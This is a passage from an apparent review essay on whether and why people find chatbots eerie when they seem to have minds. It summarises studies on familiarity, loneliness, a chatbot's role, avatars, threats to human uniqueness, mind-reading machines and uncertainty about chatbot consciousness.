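Familiarity could explain why users are more comfortable than non-users. Guingrich and Graziano considered one version of this explanation, that users stop worrying once they discover the chatbot is only a tool. Their results contradict this version, because users saw more consciousness and human likeness in Replika than non-users did.

QOSHE's *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026) summarizes four experiments by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone with models including ChatGPT and Claude. Participants attributed more mind to the models after even brief exposure. Reading selected examples of a chatbot's replies sometimes had a larger effect than talking to it, probably because many people who talked to it asked factual questions, as they would with a search engine. People who use ChatGPT only for tasks such as converting recipes may never see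 replies that make it seem to have a mind.

In the four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues, talking to the warm versions raised people's belief that AI really is conscious by about 5 points out of 100 compared with talking to the cold ones. A separate group who had a single conversation showed no significant difference a month later. So if people become more comfortable with chatbots over time, it is probably not because they stop seeing minds in them.

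In the same experiment, the advantage of a warm chatbot shrank with repeated use. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people had come to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more. This looks more like novelty wearing off than like unease. It also means that many experiments exaggerate how much a chatbot's manner matters in the long run, because they measure only first impressions.

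Guingrich and Graziano followed their survey with a randomized trial, which lets researchers see how people react to a companion chatbot they didn't choose to use. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either talked to Replika or played word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Using Replika had no significant overall effect on social health, loneliness or relationships.

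Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike and conscious again reported more positive effects on their social lives, with a correlation of .61 after one week and .71 after three. Random assignment doesn't show that this link is causal, because nobody assigned participants to see more or less of a mind in the chatbot. In the first week, people who attributed more humanlike qualities to the word games said the games had helped them more, with a correlation of .35. Part of the link may therefore reflect some people's general tendency to give high ratings.

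The trial didn't measure discomfort, but its dropout figures are indirect evidence. Twenty-eight people left before the end, about 12 from the Replika group and 16 from the word-game group, so Replika doesn't seem to have driven people away. Most people assigned to Replika apparently tolerated it for the three weeks but didn't want to keep it. Four weeks after the trial, only 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey had continued using it, while 62% of the other group had kept playing the games.

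Familiarity may also make chatbots less eerie without making them seem less threatening. In the Sentience Institute's surveys, Americans grew more worried about AI over the same years that their use of it rose sharply. A person can get used to the chatbot on her phone and still worry about what the technology will do to society.

### Wanting company

People who want a companion have a reason to see a mind in a chatbot, and perhaps to welcome one. In the randomized trial, participants who said at the start that they wanted someone to talk to, support or company later saw more humanlike qualities in Replika (correlation of .40). Loneliness was almost uncorrelated with seeing these qualities (.03). Guingrich and Graziano suggest that seeing them depends on the motivation to connect with others, which a lonely person may have lost.

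Jacobs (2025), in *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, found that lonelier people attributed more experience, but not more agency, to language models, and that this link depended on how much they had used such models before. This differs somewhat from the trial's result, but the two may be compatible. The trial combined experience, agency, consciousness and human likeness into one score, so it could have missed a link with experience alone.

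If social need makes people want a chatbot to have feelings, it might also make those feelings seem less eerie. None of these studies tested this, because they measured how much mind people saw, not how uneasy it made them. A need for company could also cause a different kind of discomfort. One user in the 2023 survey wrote that time with Replika sometimes made them sad because it reminded them of the human contact they missed.

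### What the chatbot is for

People may accept emotion in a companion chatbot that they would find strange in a tax assistant. Appel and colleagues' result for robots in nursing fits this idea, but it comes from written descriptions.

The comparison between Replika and ChatGPT users suggests the same thing, but the apps differ in much more than their stated purpose, and users chose the one that suited them. Some users also confided in ChatGPT, and some relied on Replika for practical help.

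The companion video from Chen and colleagues changed how much mind people saw in the same language models, so a chatbot's role can affect this even when the software stays the same. But the researchers didn't measure whether the video also made that mind more acceptable to people.

The topic of conversation can set expectations too. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss personal, emotional matters or UK politics. In the first session, people who discussed personal matters rated the model 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging than those who discussed politics. Most people were evidently not put off by talking to a machine about their feelings, although this result is more about users expressing emotions than about the model seeming to have them.

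An unclear role can also cause trouble. For example, a chatbot that someone treats as both a partner and a secretary may answer in the wrong role. In interviews reported in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), users described chatbots that filled several roles at once. This met different needs but created conflicting expectations, and users often had to redefine the relationship.

### Adding a face or a voice

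*In the Shades of the Uncanny Valley* (Ciechanowski et al., 2019) compared a simple text chatbot with one that had an animated, talking avatar. People found the text chatbot less uncanny and reported less negative emotion toward it. The avatar added both a face and a voice, so it's unclear which was responsible. The experiment also predates modern language models, and people may have disliked the avatar for reasons that no longer apply, such as its stiff animation and the chatbot's tendency to miss the point.

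Replika also has an avatar and offers voice calls, yet its users were no more uneasy than ChatGPT's. This is only weak evidence that an avatar need not be disturbing, because Replika users can design one they like, or ignore it and type.

A chatbot's face could unnerve even someone who believes that the software behind it feels nothing. Its expression may not match its words, its lips may lag behind its voice, or its skin may look like wax. This discomfort would fit Mori's original hypothesis about appearance and would disappear when the user switched to text, whereas discomfort at the chatbot seeming to have a mind should remain.

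### Threats to what makes people special

A chatbot could also cause discomfort by making humans seem less distinctive. If a machine can console a friend or write a love letter, these abilities no longer set humans apart. Guingrich and Graziano mention the fear of losing this distinctiveness as one reason people might dislike AI that seems conscious, citing Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten's *Blurring Human–Machine Distinctions* (2016).

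Ferrari and colleagues showed people pictures of mechanical robots, humanoid robots and androids that looked just like humans. Androids raised the most concern about harm to humans and human identity, and mechanical robots the least. In the second of two studies, people also thought androids did the most to blur the line between humans and robots, which explained their greater concern. The first study found that the robots' humanlike appearance, rather than the minds people attributed to them, accounted for the concern. The results therefore support the idea that robots threaten human distinctiveness by looking human, but don't show that seeming to have a mind poses the same threat. They are also about perceived threat rather than eeriness.

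Language models seem to change what people think is uniquely human. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects*, found that after seeing a model's responses, people rated the capacities to think and feel as less unique to humans but rated their own minds more highly. The higher self-ratings could be a defensive reaction to feeling threatened. But people defending human uniqueness would presumably also insist that machines lack these capacities, and participants instead rated the capacities as less unique to humans.

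Heavy users who felt more similar to a chatbot tended to feel less threatened by AI. Manoli and colleagues found correlations of −.25 among ChatGPT users and −.32 among Replika users, after controlling for their general attitudes to AI and their tendency to see humanlike qualities in technology. These negative correlations suggest that similarity is not threatening in itself. Perhaps a humanlike machine threatens people when they see it as a rival to humanity, but reassures them when they see it as like themselves.

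Stein and Ohler's virtual reality experiment comes closest to showing that a digital mind makes people uneasy by threatening human uniqueness. The idea is plausible for text chatbots but largely untested.

### Machines that read people's minds

A machine might also disturb people by detecting too much of what they think or feel. Grundke and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 335 and 536 people, who read about a robot called Ellix. One version said Ellix could detect people's thoughts from their eyes, facial expressions, voices and other signals, another said it could detect their emotions, and a third described it only as a useful tool.

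Participants found the robot that detected thoughts eerier than the one that detected emotions, and rated it more negatively in general. By contrast, among robots that have minds of their own, those with feelings are eerier than those with thoughts. Grundke and colleagues explain that people are used to others reading their emotions and have learned to control what they show, but normally nobody can read their thoughts, so a thought-reading machine takes away privacy they have always relied on. The result held across most of the personality traits the researchers measured.

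It is less clear how far this applies to chatbots. A chatbot can't read thoughts as Ellix could, because it only has access to what a user types, uploads or says. But it may still draw unexpected conclusions. A user who has mentioned a few late nights and a cancelled dinner might find it creepy if ChatGPT asked whether her marriage was in trouble. Even ordinary social skill can apparently make people like a machine less. Grundke and colleagues cite an experiment by Kang and Sundar in which people rated a robot more negatively when it correctly understood sarcasm than when it missed it.

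In Kirk and colleagues' experiment with a real chatbot, some participants used a version that could draw on their earlier conversations. They rated its memory of them at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the version without this access, but the access made no difference to how engaging or likeable people found the model. The warm versions gave people a stronger sense that the model understood them and was aware of their thoughts and feelings, and people liked these versions more. This is some evidence that being understood by a chatbot doesn't repel people when they have chosen what to tell it.

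The evidence that mind reading seems eerie comes from people's reactions to descriptions of robots, and the participants who read about Ellix had no control over what it detected. A good test would compare a chatbot that recalls what users told it with one that correctly guesses something they had kept to themselves.

### Not knowing whether anyone is there

Some users are troubled because they can't decide whether a chatbot is conscious. People interviewed for *The Fragility of AI Companionship* described confusion and self-doubt about their attachment to chatbots. They wondered whether they were fond of an intelligent being or had only projected their feelings onto something that reflected their own thoughts. Flattery made these doubts worse, because a chatbot that agrees with everything seems less like a separate person. Malfunctions did too, because they reminded users that they were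 talking to a machine.

This kind of discomfort is closer to the Emory researchers' idea than to Gray and Wegner's account. These users were not simply shocked to find feelings in a machine, and some might have been relieved to know for certain that the feelings were real. The Emory researchers' idea is that people become uneasy when they see a mind in something and then decide it has none, but a companion's user may go back and forth for months. Such a user could find it more upsetting to learn that the chatbot felt nothing than to believe that it felt something.

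A conversation can also become stranger as it goes deeper. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), four people talked to the robot Nao, which was running Anthropic's Claude. One of them discussed the robot's inner processes with it, and over four turns that person's rating of the conversation's strangeness rose from 2 to 5, while Claude's stayed at 2. This was one person talking to a robot, so it is only an illustration, but it suggests a problem for designers, because a chatbot that can't tell when it has begun to unsettle someone will probably carry on in the same way.
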